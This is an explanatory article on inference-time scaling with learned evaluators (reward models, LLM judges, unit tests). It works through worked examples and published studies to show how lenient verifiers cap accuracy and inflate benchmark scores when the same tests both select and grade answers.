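# When sampling and search at inference time hide defects in learned evaluators

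## How a generator, an evaluator and a search procedure work together

A large language model (LLM) generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Developers make use of this by letting a model attempt a problem many times and having a second component pick which attempt to submit. This practice is called inference scaling or test-time scaling because the extra computing happens while the model is in use ("at inference" or "at test time") rather than during training.

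*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration from OpenAI. The researchers gave GPT-3 models grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and submitted the one that a separately trained model scored highest. The gain was about what they would have expected from using a model 30 times larger.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) divides a typical system into a generator, a verifier and a sampling algorithm. The generator is the model that writes candidate answers. The verifier is a kind of evaluator, which is any component that scores or judges candidates. An evaluator is learned if its standards come from training. The sampling algorithm, or search procedure, determines how many candidates to draw and how to use their scores. Developers usually report a single figure for the whole system, the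 share of tasks it answered correctly, which depends on all three parts.

### Kinds of evaluator

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer. Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a generator on the training problems for only two passes, because its solutions became less varied with longer training. They then used it to write 100 solutions per problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. This model outputs the probability p = ORM(q, x) that solution x to question q ends in the right answer. A program can do the marking, so the labels take little effort to produce. Some of the labels are wrong, because a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, and the evaluator is trained on these too.

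A process reward model scores every step of a solution. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the score of step t is p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_{t−1}], x_t), the probability that the step is correct given the question and the steps before it. The hard part is getting labels for the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60.

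Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, estimated how good each step was without human labels. They had the generator finish the solution repeatedly from that step and based the estimate on the results. This estimate measures how well that generator does from that point on, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is valid, since a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

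Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key at all. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way round this. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model r learns to fit their choices through

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as scores of 101 and 100, and you can't tell from a single score how good an answer is.

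An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict. It needs no special training, which explains much of its popularity. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found high agreement between such judges and people, but also found that the judges tend to favour whichever answer came first and to favour long answers over better short ones. Some developers do train their judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) cites JudgeLM, a family of models fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks. An evaluator that also writes comments is usually called a critic. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) writes a short critique of a program and then a pass-or-fail verdict, and the probability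 it assigns to "pass" serves as the score.

All of these are predictions about correctness. A proof checker instead goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if it is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls this an oracle verifier. The checker may fail to accept some correct proofs, for example by running out of time, but that mostly just means more attempts are needed.

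Unit tests are an intermediate case. They run a program on a list of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Nothing about them is learned, but they don't check any input outside the list. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), 25 of the 69 programs by one small model that passed the public tests failed the fuller final tests, as did 11 of 62 by a second model. All 95 programs that failed the public tests also failed the final ones, so in this sample the public tests' only errors were accepting faulty programs. A learned evaluator can also reject correct programs, and it comes with no list of what it has checked. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws a similar contrast when it describes its own programmatic test as "checked rather than predicted".

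Learned evaluators are useful because sound checkers are rare outside formal mathematics. The same scarcity makes the evaluators' faults hard to see, since it is hard to grade an evaluator without an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Four ways to use one

In **best-of-N**, the generator produces N complete answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the search procedure submits the answer with the highest score. Scores are only compared with each other, so the procedure still submits the highest-scoring answer when all N are bad. For problems with a short final answer, Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer and submits the answer with the largest total.

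**Rejection sampling** draws answers one at a time and submits the first that scores above a set threshold. The number of draws varies. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, note that it averages one divided by the evaluator's chance of accepting a random candidate, so a stricter threshold requires more draws on average. Practical systems cap the number of draws. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, let a coding agent try each task up to eight times and stopped at the first attempt that their critic scored above 0.5. On tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, this took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice among the attempts by 17.7 percentage points.

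In **stepwise search**, a process reward model scores solutions before they are complete. In the beam search of Snell and colleagues, with 16 beams and a width of 4, the generator writes 16 possible first steps. The evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the best four. The generator then writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished or 40 rounds have passed. Finally, weighted best-of-N picks the answer. In lookahead search, a version that uses more compute, the generator runs up to k steps ahead, and the system judges the current step by the evaluator's score at that later point.

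**A critic inside an agent scaffold.** An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Its scaffold is the software around it, including the loop that feeds results back, the retry rules and any planners or critics. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads a coding agent's log every five or ten steps, in runs of up to 150 steps. The critic checks for 12 kinds of error and writes a sentence or two of general advice on each one it finds, without dictating commands. The agent receives this advice before its next step. With Claude Opus 4.6 as critic, the agent Qwen3-32B resolved 26.8% of the real software issues in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, up from 8.8%, while the cost per issue rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

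Designs also mix these. ExecuCritic ranks candidate programs, runs only the top ones, and returns the critiques to the generator if every candidate fails.

In best-of-N and rejection sampling, the evaluator only selects from answers the generator wrote without its influence. In beam search, or with a critic in the loop, the evaluator also affects which answers are generated, so it is harder to tell afterwards which component was responsible for a good result.

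### One example, counted out

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to one question and 300 of them are right. An evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The *true acceptance rate* is 270 of 300, or 90%. The *false acceptance rate* is 70 of 700, or 10%. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 270 of 340, or 79%.

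Precision depends on both the generator and the evaluator. According to *Odds Law* (2026), acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the odds start at 3 to 7 and the multiplier is 9, so the result is 27 to 7, which is the same 79%. With a weaker generator that is right only 100 times in 1,000, the evaluator accepts 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Precision drops to 50%, although the evaluator's acceptance rates haven't changed.

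Two more quantities describe the system over several draws. *Coverage*, also called pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is right. *Verified success* is the probability that the answer finally submitted is right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) writes verified success as the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability that the system selects it, given that it exists. The rounded factors below are for the generator and evaluator above, using rejection sampling with a cap on the number of draws and counting a run as a failure if the evaluator accepts nothing.

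| Draws allowed | A right answer exists (coverage) | It is the one submitted, if it exists | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 78% |

The system's score nearly triples from the top row to the bottom. The evaluator is the same in every row, and the selection factor actually falls, because with more draws it becomes likelier that a wrong answer gets through before a right one. The whole improvement comes from coverage. (It is also nearly used up, since verified success cannot pass the 79% precision however many draws the system makes.)

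Real task sets mix easy and hard questions, so coverage is lower than the average solve rate suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Selection can then lose most of the benefit of coverage. With thousands of samples per problem on the same benchmark, this model's coverage reached 98%, but accuracy from submitting the most common answer stayed near 43%. This majority vote uses no learned evaluator, but selection with a learned evaluator can leave the same kind of gap. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a user receives only the selected answer, so coverage leads to correct output only when something can recognise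 the correct candidate.

Because success depends on both the generator and the evaluator, very different evaluators can produce the same figure. Suppose a stronger generator gives 600 right answers in 1,000, and its evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. The evaluator then accepts 540 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so precision is again 79%. This evaluator accepts wrong answers at three and a half times the rate of the first, yet with unlimited draws the two systems would have the same accuracy.

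### Ranking ability and calibration

Most learned evaluators give a score on a scale, and a score can be good or bad in two separate respects.

*Ranking ability* is how often the evaluator scores a right answer above a wrong one on the same task. It is usually measured by the AUC (also AUROC), which counts ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We can calculate an AUC for the example by treating acceptance as a high score and rejection as a low one. There are 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 81% of them, the wrong one scores higher in 1%, and 18% are ties, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

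It matters that the answers being compared are on the same task, but published figures often pool answers from different tasks. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.81 for a real verifier, computed over 105,840 pooled answers to 210 questions. Pooling can raise the AUC of an evaluator that merely gives higher scores on easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to a hard one. Iyengar found that an evaluator of software patches had an AUC of 0.79 on pooled answers and 0.75 within tasks.

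*Calibration* is agreement between an evaluator's scores and how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. In the example, 79% of the 340 accepted answers are right, as are 30 of the 660 rejected ones, or about 5%. An evaluator that gave the first group 0.79 and the second 0.05 would be well calibrated. If it gave them 0.99 and 0.90 instead, every comparison between two answers would come out the same and the AUC would still be 0.90, but the scores would be badly calibrated, because only about 5% of the answers scored 0.90 would be right.

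Conversely, an evaluator that gives all 1,000 answers a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them are right, but it is useless for choosing among them because every score is the same.

The procedure determines which evaluator faults do damage. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would give the same results with the 0.99/0.90 evaluator as with the 0.79/0.05 evaluator. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.5 would accept every answer if it used the 0.99/0.90 evaluator, so its accuracy would fall from 79% to the generator's 30%.

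### What a good system score leaves open

Researchers often judge an evaluator by the performance of the system that uses it. Lightman and colleagues held the generator fixed, ran best-of-N with each reward model, and reported the share of selected solutions with the right final answer, because they reasoned that a more reliable reward model would select correct solutions more often. This seems a sound way to compare two evaluators on the same candidates, but it gives much less reason to think that the better one is good in absolute terms or would also do better in other settings. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly, yet their system still performed much better than the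 generator alone.

Testing the evaluator separately can also mislead, because evaluators that score the same on such a test can differ in how well they select attempts. Two of the critics that Wang and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.62 on coding-agent runs. When each had to choose among eight attempts, one picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time and the other 63.6%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

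People disagree about whether a good system score is evidence about the evaluator, and about whether it needs to be. The two systems that tied at 79% show why the second question matters. If the sloppier evaluator is paired with the weaker generator, which is right 300 times in 1,000, it accepts 270 right answers and 245 wrong ones. Its precision is then 52%, compared with 79% for the stricter evaluator with the same generator. A developer who never changes the generator will never see that difference, and can reasonably ask why it should count against a system that works.

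## The view that selection hides a weak evaluator

One reply to that developer is that the system may not work as well as its score suggests. Stroebl and colleagues make this case most fully in a paper first released in 2024 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Many people had hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying again until an answer passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues argue that this often fails if the check sometimes passes wrong answers, and that a common way of measuring such systems hides the failure.

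This worry is older than language models. Early program-repair tools generated patches until one passed the tests, and researchers called such patches "plausible" to avoid implying that they were correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) warned that searching a richer set of patches could make the correct ones harder to pick out, even though the set contains more of them.

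### The ceiling

On any one task, rejection sampling has no memory. An answer accepted on the hundredth draw is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first, and extra draws only make it likelier that the evaluator accepts something. Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let p be the generator's chance of being right, τ the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. A draw is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After N draws,

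verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, precision, does not depend on N, and the second approaches 1 as N grows. In the earlier example, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34, which gives the 79% limit.

If a strong model's single-try accuracy is higher than a weak model's precision, the weak model can't match it, however many attempts it makes. For example, a system whose accuracy can't exceed 79% will never match a model that is right 80% of the time on its first try.

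An evaluator that gives scores has a different accuracy ceiling for each threshold, while a pass-or-fail check has only one. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy on a task depends on the shape of the evaluator's ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold changes. A developer can therefore sometimes raise the ceiling with a stricter threshold, if the highest-scoring answers are right more often.

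### Testing it on short programs

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, each with a handful of tests. Stroebl and colleagues used these tests as the evaluator. They determined which solutions were actually correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and calculated how often a solution that passed the original tests was correct. This estimates the accuracy each model could reach with unlimited attempts.

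One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution by the model CodeGen-6B found them but also converted each one to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Among programs that passed the tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models had accuracy ceilings below the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Some of this is arithmetic, since a weaker generator writes more wrong programs, and so more of its passing programs are wrong even if the tests' acceptance rates for right and wrong programs stay fixed. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were right.

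To avoid exaggerating the gap, the researchers dropped 28 MBPP+ exercises. On these, every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it, so a fault in the benchmark seemed the more likely cause.

They also asked models to follow style rules on naming, on the length of lines and functions, or on commenting every line. For every model they tried, programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than programs that passed all the tests. Hard exercises might produce both bugs and untidy code, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. Still, the programs that most need checking are also harder for a human reviewer to read.

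### When a wrong answer costs something

On most benchmarks, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so extra attempts cannot lower the score. In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers. They shuffled the 200 HumanEval solutions for each task and took the first that passed within K attempts. A right answer earned 1 point, the penalty for a wrong one was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a run in which nothing passed scored 0. They averaged the reward over 1,000 shuffles and looked for the K that maximized it.

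The best K was often below 10, even when compute was free. At a cost of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At a high enough cost, the best K was zero, meaning the developer would do better not to use the model.

Later attempts are worse, even though each is sampled independently, because the mix of remaining tasks changes. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each row below assumes that the tests rejected all earlier attempts.

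| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

A task that reaches a third attempt is almost certainly hard, and an answer accepted at that point is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best policy is to stop after two attempts. If the penalty is four times the reward, it is best to stop after one, and if it is eight times the reward, it is best to make no attempts.

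The size of this effect varies a lot. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with K, so the best K was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a wrong answer does in any real deployment. A security hole does far more harm than a bug that a reviewer catches in a minute, so the best K for one team may be a poor guide for another.

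### One test set as both selector and benchmark

If the researchers had used the original tests both to select solutions and to grade them, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and "the gaps we identify", they write, would have been invisible. This remark about method may be the most useful part of the paper, at least for people who read benchmark results.

The running example shows how large the error can get. The middle column below is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one output, which is the score the system would receive if its own evaluator graded it.

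| Draws allowed | Score if the evaluator also grades | True verified success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27% |
| 4 | 81% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% |

The error grows from 7 to 20 points as the search gets longer. With the same generator, the weaker evaluator from earlier, which accepts 35% of wrong answers, would give a measured success rate of nearly 100% after ten draws, when the true rate was 52%. A developer who chose between the two evaluators by measured success rate would pick the worse one.

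Other kinds of search can go wrong in the same way. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models that guided the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports an even wider gap for software that AI models built. One delivery scored 100 on the cases its builder could see and 28.3 on the held-out ones.

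Selecting on a score doesn't always make the score unreliable, though. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents trained predictive models, and the researchers used one set of data to choose the best of up to ten attempts. On fresh data, the chosen attempts did almost as well as the best ones available, with an average difference of at most 0.00005 in AUC. Choosing among a few finished attempts probably leaves much less room for overfitting than repeatedly revising the work against the same score. But the researchers could only tell that their choices were good because they had held back some data.

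### Does it hold for whole repositories?

SWE-bench is closer to the work that coding agents now do than a ten-line function is. Each task is a real issue from an open-source Python project, and a patch counts as correct if it passes tests associated with the human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers vetted.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, checked how many wrong patches these tests let through. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for the code that each fix touches, then write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and tests to catch those. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. In one Django task, the fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests only tried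 passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

On 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests checked for details of the human fix that the issue didn't require. The researchers corrected these tests, but even without those tasks, the count is still 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

Other estimates are lower. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of developer tests on the passing patches of three tools, and 7.8% failed. They then used a language model to search for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human fix, and found them for 29.6% of the patches. Such a patch isn't necessarily wrong. Of the 77 they inspected by hand, 22 were certainly wrong and 51 were too unclear to call. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.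 *UTBoost* (2025) gives figures of 28.4% and 15.7% for two versions of SWE-bench, but only for tasks whose tests were already known to be inadequate.

So the premise of the ceiling argument holds for repositories, because the tests accept a substantial number of wrong patches. The stronger claim, that weak models can't match strong ones through repeated sampling, is less certain here. Yu and colleagues also give results for 29 models that used the same simple scaffold. Dividing each model's drop in score under the stronger tests by its original score shows that 21% to 34% of passing patches were wrong, depending on the model, so precision was between 66% and 79%. The best of these models solved 58% of the tasks under the stronger tests, which is below the precision of every model in the group. These figures alone therefore don't rule out weak models catching up through sampling.

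These results may well make the weak models look better than they are. Llama 4 Scout passed only 8% of the tasks, presumably mostly easy ones. With hundreds of attempts it would start to pass harder tasks, and its patches for those would probably be wrong more often. None of these studies tested this directly by drawing many patches per issue, selecting among them with the original tests, and grading the selected patches with the stronger tests.

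Developers keep reporting gains from selection. In *SWE-World* (2026), a trained evaluator chose among eight attempts at each task and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. The evaluator is separate from the benchmark's tests, so the same tests weren't used for both selection and grading. But the result doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain would remain if stronger tests graded the attempts.

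Weak checks also occur outside Python repositories. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined validators for AI-written GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Between 51.7% and 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the study's requirements. These figures are only a rough measure of AI mistakes, because the study's requirements may differ from those the kernels' generators had to meet, and the sample included handwritten kernels.

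### Where the argument is weaker

The argument doesn't apply where the checker is sound, as a proof checker is. Some ordinary tests are nearly sound. Iyengar found that the public tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, rarely accept wrong programs. But even a sound checker checks only the specification it is given. *VerusEval* (2026) looked at formal specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Fewer than half of the specifications that Verus accepted could be proved equivalent to the reference version. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since each proof attempt was limited to 20 seconds.

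Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and assumed that no correct program fails them, but real tests sometimes reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. One set of tests imported a function by a name that did not appear in the issue. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Tests that checked too little were the most common complaint about only 4.1% of the tasks in a review by AI agents and 9.4% in a review by engineers. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that at least one wrong patch had passed on 97 of them. The two studies' counts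 measure different things, because a task can be sound enough to keep and still let an occasional wrong patch through.

Tests that models write seem to reject even more correct work. In *Veritas* (2026), verifiers that coding agents wrote for 33 command-line tasks accepted only 30% to 52% of the reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as a rejection. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written test suites for HumanEval+ rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program reduced that rate to 5% or less, but left fewer suites.

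With a sound checker, wrongful rejections only add extra attempts. With an imperfect one, they also lower the highest accuracy that resampling can reach. If the evaluator in the running example accepted 45% of right answers instead of 90%, it would accept 135 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 79% to 66%. The case against resampling is therefore stronger without the generous 90% assumption.

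The experiments also used models that are now old, and unit tests instead of learned evaluators. The formula applies to any evaluator that accepts some wrong answers, and learned judges can accept many. Iyengar analysed eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. A majority vote over nine calls did no better, accepting 53.4%, because most of the judges accepted the same plausible mistakes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised verified success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

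## The view that the whole system is what should be judged

A judge that accepts half of all wrong answers can still be worth using. The judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data were that lenient, but they also accepted 93.1% of right answers. If a judge with those rates screened answers from the generator in the running example, which is right 30% of the time, accuracy among the accepted answers would rise to 44%. Any evaluator that accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones will raise accuracy. On this view, an evaluator is one part of a system and only has to be good enough for its job.

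Developers and researchers rarely state this view explicitly. They mostly imply it by reporting one score for the whole system and little about the evaluator inside it. Three arguments support this practice: choosing a good answer is often easier than writing one, several weak evaluators can be combined into a strong one, and users see only the system's output, not the evaluator's scores.

### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

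*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both generator and evaluator. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged each solution 50 times. In each judgement it first rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then checked it for errors. A solution's score was the share of the 50 verdicts in its favour. If the top three scores were within five percentage points of each other and the solutions disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the system submitted the solution that won most often.

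| Benchmark | One try | Most common answer of 200 | Search with verification | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 98%, while the best-scoring wrong answer got 76% and the most common answer got 36%. The model could identify a correct solution that it wrote only once in 200 tries, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 1.

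Zhao and colleagues also report that their system overtook o1-Preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. This result is less secure, because they compared their system with published scores for o1-Preview and it led by only one question on AIME and two on LiveBench Reasoning. When they ran o1-Preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, against 69% for their system. They ran each search only once because of the expense. A full search on an AIME question would cost about $650, or $200 if the system first discarded weak candidates after ten verdicts on each.

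The same paper contains evidence that choosing isn't easy by default. The researchers built a small benchmark from hard cases left over from their experiments and asked other models for verdicts with simple prompts. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong. Given a right and a wrong solution side by side, it picked the right one 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. o1-Preview scored 69% and 84.5% on the same two tasks. The procedure also mattered, since the Gemini system without pairwise comparisons solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than majority voting. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried self-verification on 100 samples from Llama 3.3 70B and got 78.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 78.0% for the model's first try.

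### Does verification improve with more samples?

Zhao and colleagues also claim to find an effect they call implicit scaling. They looked only at questions where at least one candidate was right, left out those that majority voting already answered correctly, and kept the number of verdicts per candidate fixed. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, although the additional wrong candidates would be expected to lower it. Their explanation is that right solutions vary in quality and the careful ones are easier to verify, so a bigger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that the evaluator can recognise.

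The opposite happened in the running example, where the chance of submitting a right answer, given that one existed, fell from 90% to 80% over ten draws. That evaluator treated all right answers alike. Suppose instead that one right answer in ten is so careful that it scores above every wrong answer. Such answers make up 3% of all draws, so a pool of 100 contains at least one 95% of the time, and best-of-N then submits a right answer. The evaluator is the same at 100 draws as at one, so a separate test on randomly chosen answers would show that it is mediocre even though the system works well.

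I find no stronger case for judging the system as a whole, though it depends on what gets the very highest scores.

If a few wrong answers score even higher, a larger pool will include them too. The experiments used at most 200 candidates per question.

A theoretical result also favours systems with an evaluator, and it doesn't assume that checking is easier than writing. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to use a budget of H tokens. The model either imitates n correct solutions from an expert, or writes n solutions itself and learns from having them marked right or wrong. The reward is the number of tokens left when the model reaches the right answer.

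In the worst case, the imitator's shortfall in reward grows at least as fast as H/√n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall of the model that learns from marks grows no faster than H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the imitator's shortfall grows as √H, so a budget 100 times larger makes it about ten times larger, while the other model's shortfall stays roughly constant.

The result holds only if the starting model's solutions to a given problem vary widely in reward and the model has a reasonable chance of doing better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that the models they tested met both conditions. In their experiments, best-of-N search also beat s1, a model trained purely by imitation, across a range of token budgets.

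Their "verifier-based" category, however, includes both reinforcement learning in which a program compares the final answer with a key and search with a learned evaluator. The theorem is a good reason to want some signal of correctness, but it does not quantify how faulty a learned evaluator can be before the advantage disappears.

### Combining weak evaluators

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines the verdicts of up to 33 judges and reward models. It turns every score into a vote to accept or reject, then weights the votes by how reliable each evaluator seems. As before, a vote to accept multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, the evaluator's true acceptance rate divided by its false acceptance rate. A vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

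The difficulty is finding t and f without thousands of marked answers. Weaver estimates them from how often evaluators agree. If evaluators i and j make their mistakes independently, and a share π of all answers is right, then

P(both accept) = π·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − π)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

The left side comes from counting votes, and five to ten labelled questions are enough to estimate π roughly. With 33 evaluators there are 528 such pairs but only 66 unknown rates, so a computer can search for the rates that fit best.

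How much a second evaluator helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two evaluators like the one in the running example make independent mistakes, both accept 243 of the 300 right answers and 7 of the 700 wrong ones, and precision rises from 79% to 97%. If the second evaluator repeats the first, precision stays at 79%, but a formula that assumes independence still gives 97%.

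With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for Llama's first try and 86.7% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The weighting was essential, because a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than the first try on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Running dozens of evaluators on every candidate takes a lot of compute, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

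Iyengar later used the scores that the Weaver team had released and got a very different result on one of the benchmarks.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First try (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Weaver, 100 candidates (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Weaver's score, 4 to 64 candidates (Iyengar) | 86–93% | about 43% |
| LLM judge (Iyengar) | about 81% | 46–49% |

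The two analyses agree on MATH-500, but on GPQA, Weaver's score did worse in Iyengar's analysis than a single call to a randomly chosen judge, and about as well as taking the model's first answer. Iyengar does not explain the 29-point gap from the original result, though one possible cause is the settings. In the original paper's tests, accuracy on GPQA dropped to 52.0% when the researchers used a standard threshold instead of a tuned one, and also when they kept every evaluator instead of dropping those that accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing.

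Selecting correct answers may also be hard on GPQA because its questions are multiple-choice. Llama 3.1 8B had a right answer among its 100 candidates on 95.2% of the questions, while the larger 70B model did on only 81.0%, presumably because the smaller model guesses more widely. A lucky guess counts towards coverage, but its reasoning offers little evidence that an evaluator could use to identify it as correct.

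Weak evaluators can combine into a strong one, at least on some benchmarks and with the right settings, but a developer can't assume that the combination will also be strong on another benchmark.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Iyengar's data also show that real judges do not err independently. Eight judges graded 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of those answers passed at least six judges, compared with about 15% expected if each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate of 50.7%.

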